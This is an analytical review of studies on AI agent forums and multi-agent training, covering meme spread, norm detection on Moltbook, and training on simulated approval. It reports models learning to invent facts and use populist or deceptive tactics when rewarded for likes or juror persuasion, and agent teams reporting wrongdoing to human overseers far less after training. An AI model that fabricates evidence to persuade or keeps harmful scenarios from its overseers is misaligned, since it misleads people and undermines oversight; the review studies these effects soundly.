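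Messages can share wording even when that wording did not help them spread. The messages in this study shared a distinctive vocabulary of resonance, nodes, protocols and persistent memory. To test whether selection had favored these words, Papadopoulos and colleagues had the same language model write new messages that had not undergone selection. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the new messages and 99% of the selected ones. Science-fiction talk of agents as "nodes" appeared in 86% of the new messages and 79% of the selected ones.

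Most of the vocabulary therefore came from the model that wrote the messages, and other models except Llama 3.3 produced it too. So two agents can both write about "resonance" on a forum without having read each other's posts. Removing these themes did make messages somewhat less effective, particularly the harmful ones.

### Shared subjects and separate styles

*AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) describes a live social network for images on which 1,007 agents post, comment and follow one another. People can only watch and give likes. Every prompt to an agent begins with a 100- to 300-word description of its artistic identity. Each agent uses GPT-4o to decide what to do and to write a prompt for a separate image generator.

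The feed has no ranking. An agent sees recent posts from accounts it follows and up to ten others drawn at random, so likes cannot make a post more visible and thereby bring it more likes.

Agents can reply to an image with another image. One agent posted a lion in the style of a medieval manuscript, and others replied with lions in the style of a graphic novel, an art deco poster and a line drawing. Shin found 498 chains of such replies, with an average depth of about four and a maximum of 60. The agents had no instruction to build chains, although replying with an image was one of the six actions they could choose.

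Shin compared images using CLIP, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. Neighbouring images in a chain had an average similarity of 0.702, against 0.626 for randomly paired replies. The subject of one image therefore influenced the next, as expected, since the agent had just seen the image it was answering.

For style, Shin averaged each agent's images over three-day windows. The measure is

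similarity to the agents it had interacted with − similarity to randomly chosen agents

with the agent's images from the following window. The average over 457 observations was 0.0011, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0028 to 0.0048. Shin concludes that agents kept their own styles despite contact with others.

The measure does not subtract how similar the agents were beforehand, so strictly it captures resemblance rather than change. The result is also hard to reconcile with Shin's finding that connected agents' images were about 20% more similar than those of unconnected agents. But a separate test based on texture also found no significant convergence, which supports the conclusion.

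Agents that received more negative comments changed their images slightly less in the next window than agents that received fewer. The correlation was only −0.084 and criticism was not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence that criticism strengthens a style, and somewhat better evidence that criticism does not easily change one.

The evidence that themes spread is weaker than it first appears. Shin sorted the images into 90 themes and counted how many other agents posted on each theme within 48 hours of its first appearance. Half of the themes had at least one such follower. Shin reports an average reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology, of 4.13, where anything above 1 would mean that a theme keeps spreading. But this figure assumes that only a third of followers were observed. The observed average was about 1.4 followers per theme.

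A follower also may not have seen the first image. Two agents with an interest in landscapes may both post a volcano in the same week, and Shin acknowledges that frequent posting can produce such coincidences. Shin's sensitivity check adds to the uncertainty. It puts the share of spreading themes at 70% or more for a range of settings that includes the main one, but the share reported for the main setting is 50%.

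The agents' styles stayed stable partly because of the experiment's design. Every prompt began with a description of the agent's style, the agents did not accumulate memories of others across sessions, and the image generator never saw the feed. Shin expects that weakening any of these constraints would allow more drift. Similarly, agents with detailed personas on a text forum might keep their tone while adopting one another's topics and templates, because the personas fix tone but not the other two.

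### How far the results depend on the simulation

One objection to herding experiments is that their results depend on how agents learn about others' choices. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examines an earlier study in which an agent read a summary of how many peers had chosen each answer. Advanced models recognised the classic conformity experiment behind this set-up. When agents took part in a round-table discussion instead of reading a summary, the herd effect was much smaller, and in some versions it vanished.

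This is a serious problem for anyone using agents to learn about people. It matters less for the study of agent forums, where agents do see others' approval as a printed count. Even so, an agent that recognises an experiment may not behave as it would on a working site.

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the researcher's choices. EASE (environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation) is a way of setting up simulations so that a researcher can change one part without changing the rest.

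They first tested whether agents are more active when a recommendation algorithm selects their feed than when the feed is chronological. When each agent could take at most 12 actions per round, they found no meaningful difference, because nearly all the agents were close to the limit. When they raised the limit to 20, agents averaged 16.9 actions with the algorithm and 15.6 without it.

More than 16 actions on a feed of ten posts is implausible, so the researchers instructed the agents to behave more realistically. The strictest instructions reduced activity to about two actions per round, and the difference between the feeds narrowed or disappeared. More of the difference remained with a larger model from the same family. The same simulation could support the conclusion that feed algorithms increase activity or that they don't, depending on the limit, the prompt and the model.

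Prompts can also change how alike agents sound. Sarangi and colleagues rewrote the instruction that tells agents how to choose an action, asking for careful, impulsive or attention-seeking behaviour. This had a larger effect on how much the agents' writing differed than switching from GPT-4o mini to the stronger GPT-4o. Richer personas widened the range of opinions but barely affected the variety of wording. If agents on a simulated forum came to write alike, researchers would therefore have to check whether the instruction had caused it.

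The choice of model can reverse a finding. The researchers rebuilt an earlier simulation in which agents ended up agreeing with their neighbours in the network. The final correlation between neighbours' opinions was 0.41 with GPT-4o mini and −0.11 with Qwen3.5-4B in the same set-up. This is a particular concern for the feed experiments of Peng and of Li, each of which used a single model. Herding on visible counts has broader support, since it appeared in all 13 models that Hashemi and colleagues tried.

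Li and colleagues compared their news experiment with a field study on YouTube, in which each extra percentage point of news in people's recommendations raised the share of news in what they watched by 1.36 points. Among the agents, each extra point of news in the feed raised news's share of their actions by 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The effect on the agents was close to the effect on people, although watching a video and liking a tweet are different behaviours. The researchers had no comparable human study for moving posts to the top, which had the largest effect.

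Researchers also choose the ranking rule, and the simulations used very different ones. Peng and colleagues combined recency, topic and followed accounts, Li and colleagues used random timestamps, and Shin used no ranking. In the Reddit version of OASIS and the sorted worlds of the song experiment, agents' approval directly affected the order that later agents saw. But the songs, like those in the original experiment, never changed, so no author could respond to a song's success by writing another like it.

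## Models trained on audience approval or a shared reward

Unlike the songs in that experiment, a model can change if a developer trains it on its audience's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents to succeed at shared tasks. Those agents developed settled uses for emoji on their message board, although they got no reward for reactions.

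### Training on a simulated audience's choices

El and Zou gave their models three tasks: to write a sales pitch for a product, a campaign statement for a candidate, or a social media post about a news article. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing. In the social media task, training works as follows:

1. The model receives an article and instructions to write the post that will get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".
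2. It writes two posts, each after some private reasoning.
3. Twenty simulated users read both posts. Each user is GPT-4o mini playing a character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. It writes down its thoughts and picks the post it would like.
4. The post that most users prefer becomes a training example, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other post plays no further part.

This method, rejection fine-tuning, makes the model write more like the winners. A post that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0. The alternative, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each user thought of the two posts. Those thoughts can show which parts of a post worked, while a vote applies to the whole post.

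El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with each method, and used GPT-4o to check the test outputs for misbehaviour. In posts and campaign statements, GPT-4o counted any quantitative claim missing from the source as disinformation. It also checked for populist slogans, encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts, and sales claims that could break consumer-protection law.

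The experiment covers only part of a feedback loop. Votes change the weights, which change the writing, but other authors have no feed in which to read the winning posts.

### The rates behind the percentages

In El and Zou's most striking result, training Qwen with text feedback raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Engagement here means a win rate, because every user had to like one of two posts. The trained model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's, where 50% would be a tie. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 posts.

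An increase from 17 to 49 is unlikely to be due to chance. But Llama produced less disinformation after training, even though its posts also got more likes. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with a second audience, describing each user only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area.

| Posts with disinformation | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
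|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, users with biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, users with biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, users with demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, users with demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

Disinformation rose in three of the eight comparisons, all of them with Qwen. After training with text feedback, Qwen's disinformation rate was 4.79% with both audiences, an increase of 189% with one and 77% with the other because the starting rates differed. The instructions for writing a post don't mention the audience, so the untrained model's two rates should differ only by chance. A difference of about ten disinformation posts at the start was enough to reduce the headline increase from 189% to 77%.

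El and Zou also report that disinformation rose by 71% on average with the first audience. This is the average of four percentage changes, and Qwen's are large because its disinformation rates started low. The average rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of about 11%.

For sales and elections, the abstract combines figures from different training runs. It pairs 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but Llama achieved that sales gain with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from text feedback, which raised the share of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to 27. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but hardly changed its sales win rate.

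For the elections task, the abstract combines results from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. In the Llama run, disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% of statements and populist rhetoric from 23% to 25%.

The increase in populist rhetoric is the best supported of these results because it appeared with both models, both methods and both audiences, and the starting rates were high enough that a few statements could not account for it. In one example, the untrained model's statement described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the versions produced after training with either method included an attack on the "radical progressive left".

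### What the detector could miss

El and Zou checked each of GPT-4o's tests by hand on 20 examples. In the test for disinformation in posts, they disagreed with GPT-4o about one of the ten positive examples and one of the ten negative ones. The second disagreement matters more because nearly all posts are negative.

If GPT-4o misses an invented number in one of every ten posts that it passes, the true count would be about 116 posts before training and 142 after, an increase of 22% instead of 189%. If it misses only one in a hundred, the true count would still more than double. A check of ten posts is too small to show which rate is right.

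The definition is also narrow. It counts a post that adds a correct population figure from general knowledge as disinformation, but not one that invents a quotation.

Choosing the better of two posts can also at most double the share that contain an invented number, even if such posts win every comparison. If 1.66% of candidate posts contain one, at most 3.3% of the winners can. When users had biographies, Qwen's final rate was above that limit with both methods. The counts are small, so the excess may be chance. If it isn't, the model must have learned something broader than a preference for invented numbers.

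The model trained with text feedback may have learned that users like concrete detail, and then supplied detail that the article did not contain. One of El and Zou's examples fits this explanation. In a post about a bombing, the untrained model gave no death toll. After rejection fine-tuning, it gave the article's figure of at least 78. After text feedback, it wrote that 80 people had died.

Training might also make a small model less careful regardless of what the audience prefers. El and Zou compared their trained models with the untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained without the audience's preferences. Training another copy on randomly chosen posts would show how much of the change came from the audience's approval.

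### Whether people would reward the same writing

A model can learn to please a simulated audience in ways that would not work on people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often have quirks, such as agreeing with a model's errors, which the model can learn to exploit during training. Training on text feedback is especially prone to this because the model learns to predict GPT-4o mini's words and may pick up its style.

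El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated shoppers. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people, at least for sales. The test didn't include social media posts or measure whether people preferred the misleading descriptions in particular.

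El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented facts because they know things the article does not mention. Evidence from conversations gives only limited support for this idea. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with human participants, and told the models they could lie. They found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them. However, later corrections reversed the effect, and arguments against conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief.

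The objection about simulated users only partly applies to an agent forum, because the readers there are language models. They may still vote differently from GPT-4o mini playing film characters.

### A related experiment with a simulated juror

The closest thing to a replication is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026), which trained models to persuade a single listener rather than to compete for likes. The material came from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The trained model played the prosecutor, and another model played a juror who reported, after each of three speeches, how likely it was to convict. The reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

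Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to identify than in a free-form post. When the juror began at a 10% chance of conviction, the prosecutors shifted its belief by 86 percentage points after 100 training steps, up from 49 for one model and 37 for the other. Their inventions rose from about one per case to more than six. They also invented more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of their training.

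These results support El and Zou's main claim and show a much larger effect, although the same model acted as juror and judged the speeches. The trained prosecutors also probably adapted their habits to the simulated listener. They used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which suits a juror that reports its belief as a number.

Across 8,800 trials, speeches that used false information tended to shift the juror more, but so did speeches that appealed to logic. The reward did not depend on whether the method was honest, so training could favour whichever method the model found easier. Wei and colleagues found that the models became worse at recognising evidence they had invented, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies.

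Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Teaching them to spot invented evidence made them nearly perfect at it but hardly changed how they argued. Subtracting reward for each unacceptable tactic worked better and cut such tactics by more than half, but the models then improved much less in persuasiveness. A developer who trained on upvotes would face a similar choice between limiting these tactics and making the model more persuasive.

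### One reward for a whole team

In Zarov and colleagues' experiment, the model, Avalon-M1-Mini, plays every member of a small company. One agent is the chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in the text in their contexts, such as their job descriptions and past actions. They share files and a message board with channels, direct messages and emoji reactions.

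A rollout is one team's complete attempt at a task. Training compares the rewards from 16 rollouts of the same task. If the average reward is 0.5 and one rollout earns 0.8, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely, including their messages and reactions. If a rollout earns 0.3, training makes everything in it less likely. This method doesn't estimate which agent or message helped, so a pointless emoji can gain credit from a good result, but over many tasks it should lose credit about as often.

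Training ran for 200 steps on 147 kinds of task, from software projects to sports betting. Rollouts had a time limit, which rose from two hours to about five. Agents that divided their work well could earn more before time ran out.

Several working habits became more common during training. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, "lead" engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The other specialists read a lead's work log 15 times as often as another colleague's.

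### How a thumbs-up came to mean "read"

Thumbs-up reactions rose from about 0.5 per rollout at the start of training to about 8 at the end. Average rollout length also grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, so reactions per hour rose about eightfold. Agents also communicated more per hour, which gave them more posts to react to. Team size had an even stronger effect. In the second half of training, reactions grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power 2.62, so a team of eight exchanged about six times as many as a team of four.

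Zarov and colleagues studied 1.24 million emoji reactions from the last seven steps of training. Specialists gave 80% of these reactions, and 94% were on specialists' posts. They report that a thumbs-up often meant that a teammate had read the message. Other emoji also acquired regular uses. Some marked finished work, open questions or high scores, others went on alarms or on jokes in the #random channel, and one was mostly the chief executive's sign-off.

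El and Zou's experiment rewards likes during training, whereas Avalon rewards agents for how well the team does its task. A thumbs-up in Avalon is only a message, and agents gain nothing from collecting them, so a search for approval cannot explain the increase. If Zarov and colleagues had rewarded reactions instead, nine agents with the same weights could have learned to approve every post, and the agent that wrote a post would have learned nothing from a thumbs-up.

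The reason for the increase in reactions is still unclear. Acknowledging a message with one emoji may save a team from repeating questions or writing replies. The habit may also have spread along with other behaviour that helped teams succeed. Zarov and colleagues say it is unresolved how much individual practices contribute to performance. Training a team without the reaction tool would test this directly.

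### Shorter sentences without a private code

Over training, the agents also left more small words out of their reasoning. An agent might write "check parser, then run tests" where it would once have written "I should check the parser and then run the tests". Zarov and colleagues measured this by counting the words "a", "an" and "the" per 100 words of reasoning, excluding code. The count fell, but not steadily.

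They suggest that the agents were saving time, since every extra word delays the next action. They did not test this explanation, and only 35–50% of rollouts in a typical step reached the time limit. Leaner sentences also did not always mean less reasoning. In one of the cooperation games that Zarov and colleagues ran on saved versions of the model, later versions wrote about 1,100 words of reasoning per agent, compared with 700 for earlier ones.

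Anyone who reads English can follow a phrase with its articles dropped, such as "check parser", but an outsider would have to learn an invented abbreviation. Zarov and colleagues do not describe any coined terms of that kind. They also measured private reasoning rather than posts. Teammates could read one another's reasoning, so the style might have spread within a team, but the measurements don't show whether it did.

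### Less cooperation without enforcement, and fewer reports to humans

A shared reward did not make the agents more cooperative in general. In a public goods game, each agent could keep its tokens or put them into a pool that benefited everyone. Average contributions fell from 81% at step 100 to 31% at step 150, then recovered to about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Cooperation outside the training tasks therefore depended on enforcement, which Bicchieri says some people need to follow a social norm.

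Zarov and colleagues also tested how teams dealt with wrongdoing. They modelled the scenarios on a July 2026 incident in which isolated agents coordinated on an improvised message board and none alerted a human. They ran each scenario 30 times on ten saved versions of the model, the earliest from step 50.

| Scenario | Harmful option | Refusal | Reports to human overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Remove a human committee's control | No agent did it | All runs at step 50; at most 7% from step 100 |
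| Cyberattack | Join an attack to pass an evaluation | No agent did it | 77% of runs at step 50; 0–3% from step 150 |
| Whistleblowing | Sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of agents at step 50; 36–38% at steps 165–170; 53% at step 200 |

In the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, reports almost disappeared and did not recover. In the whistleblowing scenario, they fell, recovered to 68% by step 190 and then dipped again. The overall change was not significant. The agents usually still recognised the problem. Even in the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in nearly every run up to step 180. By step 200, this had fallen to 70% of runs.

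Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They hypothesize that nothing in training rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but they stress that the experiments do not isolate the cause. Because they had no comparable model trained only as a single agent, they cannot tell whether teamwork mattered or any long training on tasks would have had the same effect. In the cyberattack scenario, they also had to change the model that played the attackers for the last three versions, but reports had almost vanished before then.

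The decline in reporting to outsiders may not reflect a social norm against it. Such a norm would require agents to expect silence from one another or to disapprove of those who report, and Zarov and colleagues do not describe such disapproval. The messages they quote condemn the wrongdoing itself, and one agent offered to forfeit its bonus rather than approve a dangerous product.

### Whether a habit in the weights is a convention

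The thumbs-up has some features of a convention. It helps agents work together, a tick could have worked just as well, and the shared reward gives every agent the same interest in being understood. But Lewis's definition also requires agents to use the thumbs-up because others do, which is hard to establish when the agents share weights.

In the naming game, the weights stayed fixed, and groups running on the same model could settle on different names because their histories differed. In Avalon, each rollout starts with an empty message board and agents remember nothing from earlier teams, so habits persist only through the weights. When training changes the weights, it changes both the agent that sends a thumbs-up and the agent that receives it, in every team at once.

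After training, two copies that have never met will therefore tend to use the same emoji for the same purpose. If they did so on a forum, it would be a habit they already shared. *Convention for One* proposes that a single individual can hold a convention, which may describe this case better than Lewis's account of conventions in a population.

The origin of the habit is also uncertain. People already use a thumbs-up to acknowledge messages at work, and the model was trained on vast amounts of human text. Before the team training, it was also trained on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. Zarov and colleagues say they do not know how far such influences shaped their agents' roles, and the same uncertainty applies to the agents' use of emoji. Training may have led the agents to use an existing human convention more often rather than create a new one.

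Repeating the training from the same starting point would help show why agents settle on a particular symbol. If they learned to mark messages as read with a tick in some runs and with a thumbs-up in others, the choice would depend on the history of training and not just on the text the model had already been trained on. A separate test could place an agent that had learned to use the thumbs-up among teammates that use the tick, to see whether it switches.

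## Formats, shorthand and rule enforcement observed on Moltbook

Researchers looking for conventions on Moltbook have to work from what its agents published, because nobody can restart the site from the same point or place its agents with new teammates. Much of the published material is repetition.

### Repeated messages and titles

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the site's first three and a half days. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of these messages, and seven texts accounted for 16.1%. The most common, which begins "we are drowning in text", appeared 2,623 times. Another, with 2,050 copies, advertised a Trump-themed cryptocurrency.

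Memes often change as they spread, so Holtz also looked for near-copies by comparing the words in random pairs of unique messages. Only 0.20% of the pairs shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. Holtz concludes that agents copied templates word for word instead of adapting them. But random pairs are a poor way to find variants. If 4% of unique messages were variations on one joke, only 0.16% of random pairs (0.04 × 0.04) would contain two of them, so Holtz's figure doesn't rule out a joke that popular.

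*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merges ten public datasets into a record of the site's first month, from 27 January to 28 February, covering 148,335 agents, about a million posts and three million comments. It counts a title as a template if it appears at least three times, and reports a template rate of 30.4%. This definition catches only exact repeats, so it would miss the format shared by "Day 12 of running an inbox" and "Day 13 of running an inbox". It would also count "Hello, Moltbook" as a template if three agents each used it to title their first post, even if none had seen the others' posts.

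### How MoltNet identifies norms

To find formats that belong to a particular community, Feng and colleagues took the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts and followed three steps in each:

1. A small language model turned every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. An algorithm called X-means sorted the posts into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters itself, weighing a closer fit against a penalty for complexity.
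3. A larger language model read the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster and judged whether they followed a writing norm, answering yes, maybe or no.

The judge's instructions defined a norm as a structured format unique to the community, such as marketplace posts that all list the item, price and condition. The judge classified 406 of the 861 clusters as norms. Of the 189 submolts, 130 (68.8%) had at least one such cluster.

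Feng and colleagues checked the judge against the token-minting posts described below, which a simple text search can recognise. Among the clusters with a "yes", nearly 100% of posts matched the search in those where the judge's summary mentioned minting, and almost none did in the rest. The judge can therefore identify minting posts, but these are the easiest case because they consist of computer code. The check does not test whether the judge was right to find a norm in any of the other clusters, and Feng and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements.

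The procedure also favours a "yes". The judge received ten posts from one cluster and none from other submolts, so it could not check whether a format was unique to the community. The algorithm had already grouped the posts by similarity, and the judge received the ten most typical of the cluster. A submolt counts as having a norm if even one of its clusters gets a "yes". With an average of 4.6 clusters per submolt, a judge that wrongly answered "yes" for one cluster in five would find a norm in roughly 60% of submolts that had none.

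A cluster can show that similar posts recur, where they appear and how many accounts write them, but not whether those accounts read one another, would switch formats if others did, or disapprove when a post breaks the pattern. Lewis's definition of a convention requires that they would switch if others did, and Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires something close to disapproval.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers Moltbook's first twelve days. One of the topics it identifies is praise for the cryptocurrency Nano (XNO), which corresponds to a tight group of fourteen accounts with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. The accounts write similar posts in the same few submolts, as members of a community with its own customs would, but their names suggest a campaign.

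Labels can also suggest more than the posts support. Li, Ma and colleagues sorted post titles into 150 topics and named one "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement". The name implies a motive, although the topic is only a group of similar titles. Holtz found identity-related words in 68.1% of unique messages, but the word list includes "think", "feel" and "being", so "I think this script is broken" would count.

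### The mbc-20 flood

In February, one format overwhelmed all the others. A typical post read, in full:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

This is JSON, a way of writing data that programs can read. It names a protocol (mbc-20), an operation, a token and an amount. Minting a token means claiming newly created units of it. Ayan (2026) explains in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* that outside developers, not Moltbook's operators, adapted the protocol from a Bitcoin scheme called BRC-20. A program outside Moltbook reads the posts and credits tokens to the agents that published them. An agent with a linked wallet can then claim its tokens on a blockchain. The format spread quickly as owners configured their agents to take part.

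Minting and related commands in this format made up 57.2% of all posts in MoltNet. More than half of these posts appeared on 9 February, when agents published 356,389, or 96% of that day's total. Without that day, the share for the month would be about 36%. In Ayan's data, which run to 29 March, 62.8% of posts were transactions, based on a wider filter that also includes wallet registrations and commands for launching tokens.

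*There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes similar floods of messages on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where people copied the Bitcoin scheme. At the peak, such messages made up nearly 90% of all transactions on some networks, and over 99% of the messages were for minting tokens rather than trading them.

The format was a meme among developers, who copied it from one system to the next and adapted it to each. Agents could change it less because the program that credits tokens had to be able to parse their posts.

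The format fits Lewis's idea of a convention less well. An agent writes "mint" because the program requires that word. If all the other agents switched to "claim", it should still write "mint" until somebody changed the program. The choice of token may come closer to a convention. Ayan found at least 29 tokens, and each owner has a reason to choose one that others are choosing, because a token that nobody else wants is worth little.

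Agents might also have picked up minting from posts they read, but Ayan's figures suggest that few agents that were already posting did so. About 116,000 agents published transactions, and 6,362 of them, or 3.7% of all authors, also published ordinary posts. Ayan could date the first post of each kind for 6,142 of them, and 2,580 of those had published an ordinary post first. About 2% of the minting agents are therefore known to have posted anything else before they began minting. The figures don't show whether the others read the forum or commented before their first mint.

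Most of the episode was therefore planned coordination, and it was automated spam to anyone who came to the forum for conversation. Developers wrote a specification, owners told their agents to follow it, and the reward was tokens rather than upvotes.

### Complaints about minting

Feng and colleagues used the flood of minting posts to look for rule enforcement. They excluded 29 submolts whose descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency protocols, tokens or trading, which left 160. Minting posts had appeared in 47 of these. The researchers then searched all 160 for "reaction posts", which discuss the minting in ordinary language, and found 886 in 90 submolts.

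| Type of reaction post | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong complaint, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam" | 217 | 24% |
| Soft complaint, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" | 88 | 10% |
| Neutral mention | 581 | 66% |

Bicchieri's test for a norm is whether breaching it causes annoyance. By that test, 305 complaints are better evidence of a norm than any number of similar posts. The complaints suggest that those who made them expect a forum to contain conversation.

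The complaints may not have enforced anything. They were separate posts addressed to readers in general, about one for every 2,000 minting posts. According to Ayan, only 8.2% of transactional posts received any comment, and almost all of those comments came from the same automated minting accounts. An agent that minted tokens would rarely have met with disapproval, and its owner, who could have stopped it, might never have seen a complaint.

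Feng and colleagues also report enforcement across community boundaries, because complaints appeared in 30 of the 60 submolts that discussed minting but had no minting posts. However, an agent can read a feed that mixes posts from many submolts, so one that complains about its feed in m/philosophy may be objecting to what it has just read rather than defending another community.

The complaints may also come from training. Language models are trained on many human complaints about spam, so an agent with no experience of Moltbook might still complain about a page full of JSON. Showing such a page to newly created agents would test this.

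### Warnings about risky instructions

Manik and Wang (2026) looked for norm enforcement in replies in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. Their sample has 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained a term from a list that included "run", "use", "how to", "should" and "must", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) qualified. They used a second set of keywords to classify each comment as endorsement, norm enforcement, toxicity or other. Words such as "unsafe" and "risky" marked a comment as norm enforcement.

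Most comments fell under "other". Among the rest, endorsements outnumbered warnings, and toxic comments were rare. Warnings made up a larger share of comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and endorsements a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang chart these shares without stating the percentages. They call the difference significant but report no statistical test in their results.

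They interpret the difference as selective social regulation, but the keyword method can't distinguish "this is risky, don't run it" from "nothing risky here, works fine". Posts that tell readers to run something are also more likely to be about software, where commenters mention risk more often whether or not they object to the post.

Keywords performed poorly on Moltbook in another study. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) used a different word list to find comments that challenge a post. A language model that reviewed the results confirmed 66% of the challenges found on Reddit but only 22% of those found on Moltbook. Follow-ups appeared in just 1.8% of the Moltbook cases, so there is little sign that challenges led agents to correct themselves.

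Even a genuine warning may not reflect a Moltbook norm. Developers train models to caution people about unsafe actions, so an agent might give the same warning if it encountered the instruction anywhere else. Evidence of a norm would have to include behavior that the model doesn't already show alone, such as warning more often after seeing other agents warn.

### A lobster religion and its vocabulary

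The best-known early meme is Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion with teachings about memory and identity. One of its tenets is that the shell must be shed. Price and colleagues cite an account by the writer Scott Alexander, which is a case report rather than a measurement. They conclude that it is impossible to tell from public records how much of the religion came from human prompting.

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined whether the religion was a self-spreading idea. One post called on agents to "Spread the Clawspel" through Discord, Slack and their owners' social networks. It listed questions to raise with other agents, a website and a command for installing the religion's files, and added, "This is not marketing. This is ministry." One agent wrote most of the posts about the religion. Other agents kept posting about it for a little while after that agent slowed down, but they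 wrote fewer than ten of the posts with the installation command.

The word "crustafarian" spread further than the practice of the religion. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 521 agents had used the word, in over 80 submolts. An agent can use it to mock the religion or ask what it is, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents believe in it.

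Lin and colleagues tested whether words on Moltbook settled into stable meanings. They trained a separate model on each of eight weeks of Moltbook text. Each model places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so a change in a word's neighbours indicates a change in how agents use it. Early on, the neighbours of "crustafarian" included "tenets" and "lorb", a word from that religion. Later, they included "scripture" and "taoism". The neighbours of "moltspay", a payment tool, changed from other payment services to unrelated command-line tools.

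Words across Moltbook's vocabulary drifted about twice as far from week to week as words on Reddit did. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise reports constant turnover in vocabulary.

Lin and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the drift over time by measuring whether a word that shifted a lot between two weeks tended to shift a lot between the next two. The average correlation was 0.167 on Moltbook and 0.313 on Reddit. Putting the weeks in random order produced a result like Moltbook's 41% of the time, but almost never one like Reddit's. They argue that human communities build up shared meanings that limit later change, while agents start again from the same fixed weights.

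Moltbook's youth could also explain the difference. To check this, Lin and colleagues examined the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a Reddit community founded in February 2025, and found a correlation of 0.082. They stress that this result, unlike Moltbook's, would be unlikely if the weeks were in random order. But the correlation is only half the size of Moltbook's, so the comparison is weak evidence that new human communities settle their vocabulary sooner than agents do. Their explanation also assumes that agents have no lasting memory, but OpenClaw agents can save notes and reread them in later sessions.

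The phrase "my human", which agents use for their owners, may also be in-group vocabulary. Holtz found it in 9.4% of messages and describes it as an apparent cultural norm. It was already that common within days of the launch. Agents may have learned it from one another that quickly, but a shared model or instruction file could also have supplied it to all of them at once.

### Claims about agents as a group

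A phrase such as "we agents" can make the agents using it sound like a community with common interests. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied when such claims appear. They selected posts published between 19 April and 3 May 2026 about court rulings and regulation, security threats, and recognition of AI systems, such as new benchmark results. They compared these with 300 posts that were not about outside events.

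A strong identity claim had to refer to AI agents as a group and do at least two of three other things: describe a shared situation, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or state what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do. A language model labelled the posts.

| Subject of post | Posts | Strong identity claims |
|---|---|---|
| No outside event | 300 | 3.0% |
| Law and governance | 236 | 11.9% |
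| Security threats | 465 | 4.3% |
| Recognition of AI | 361 | 5.8% |

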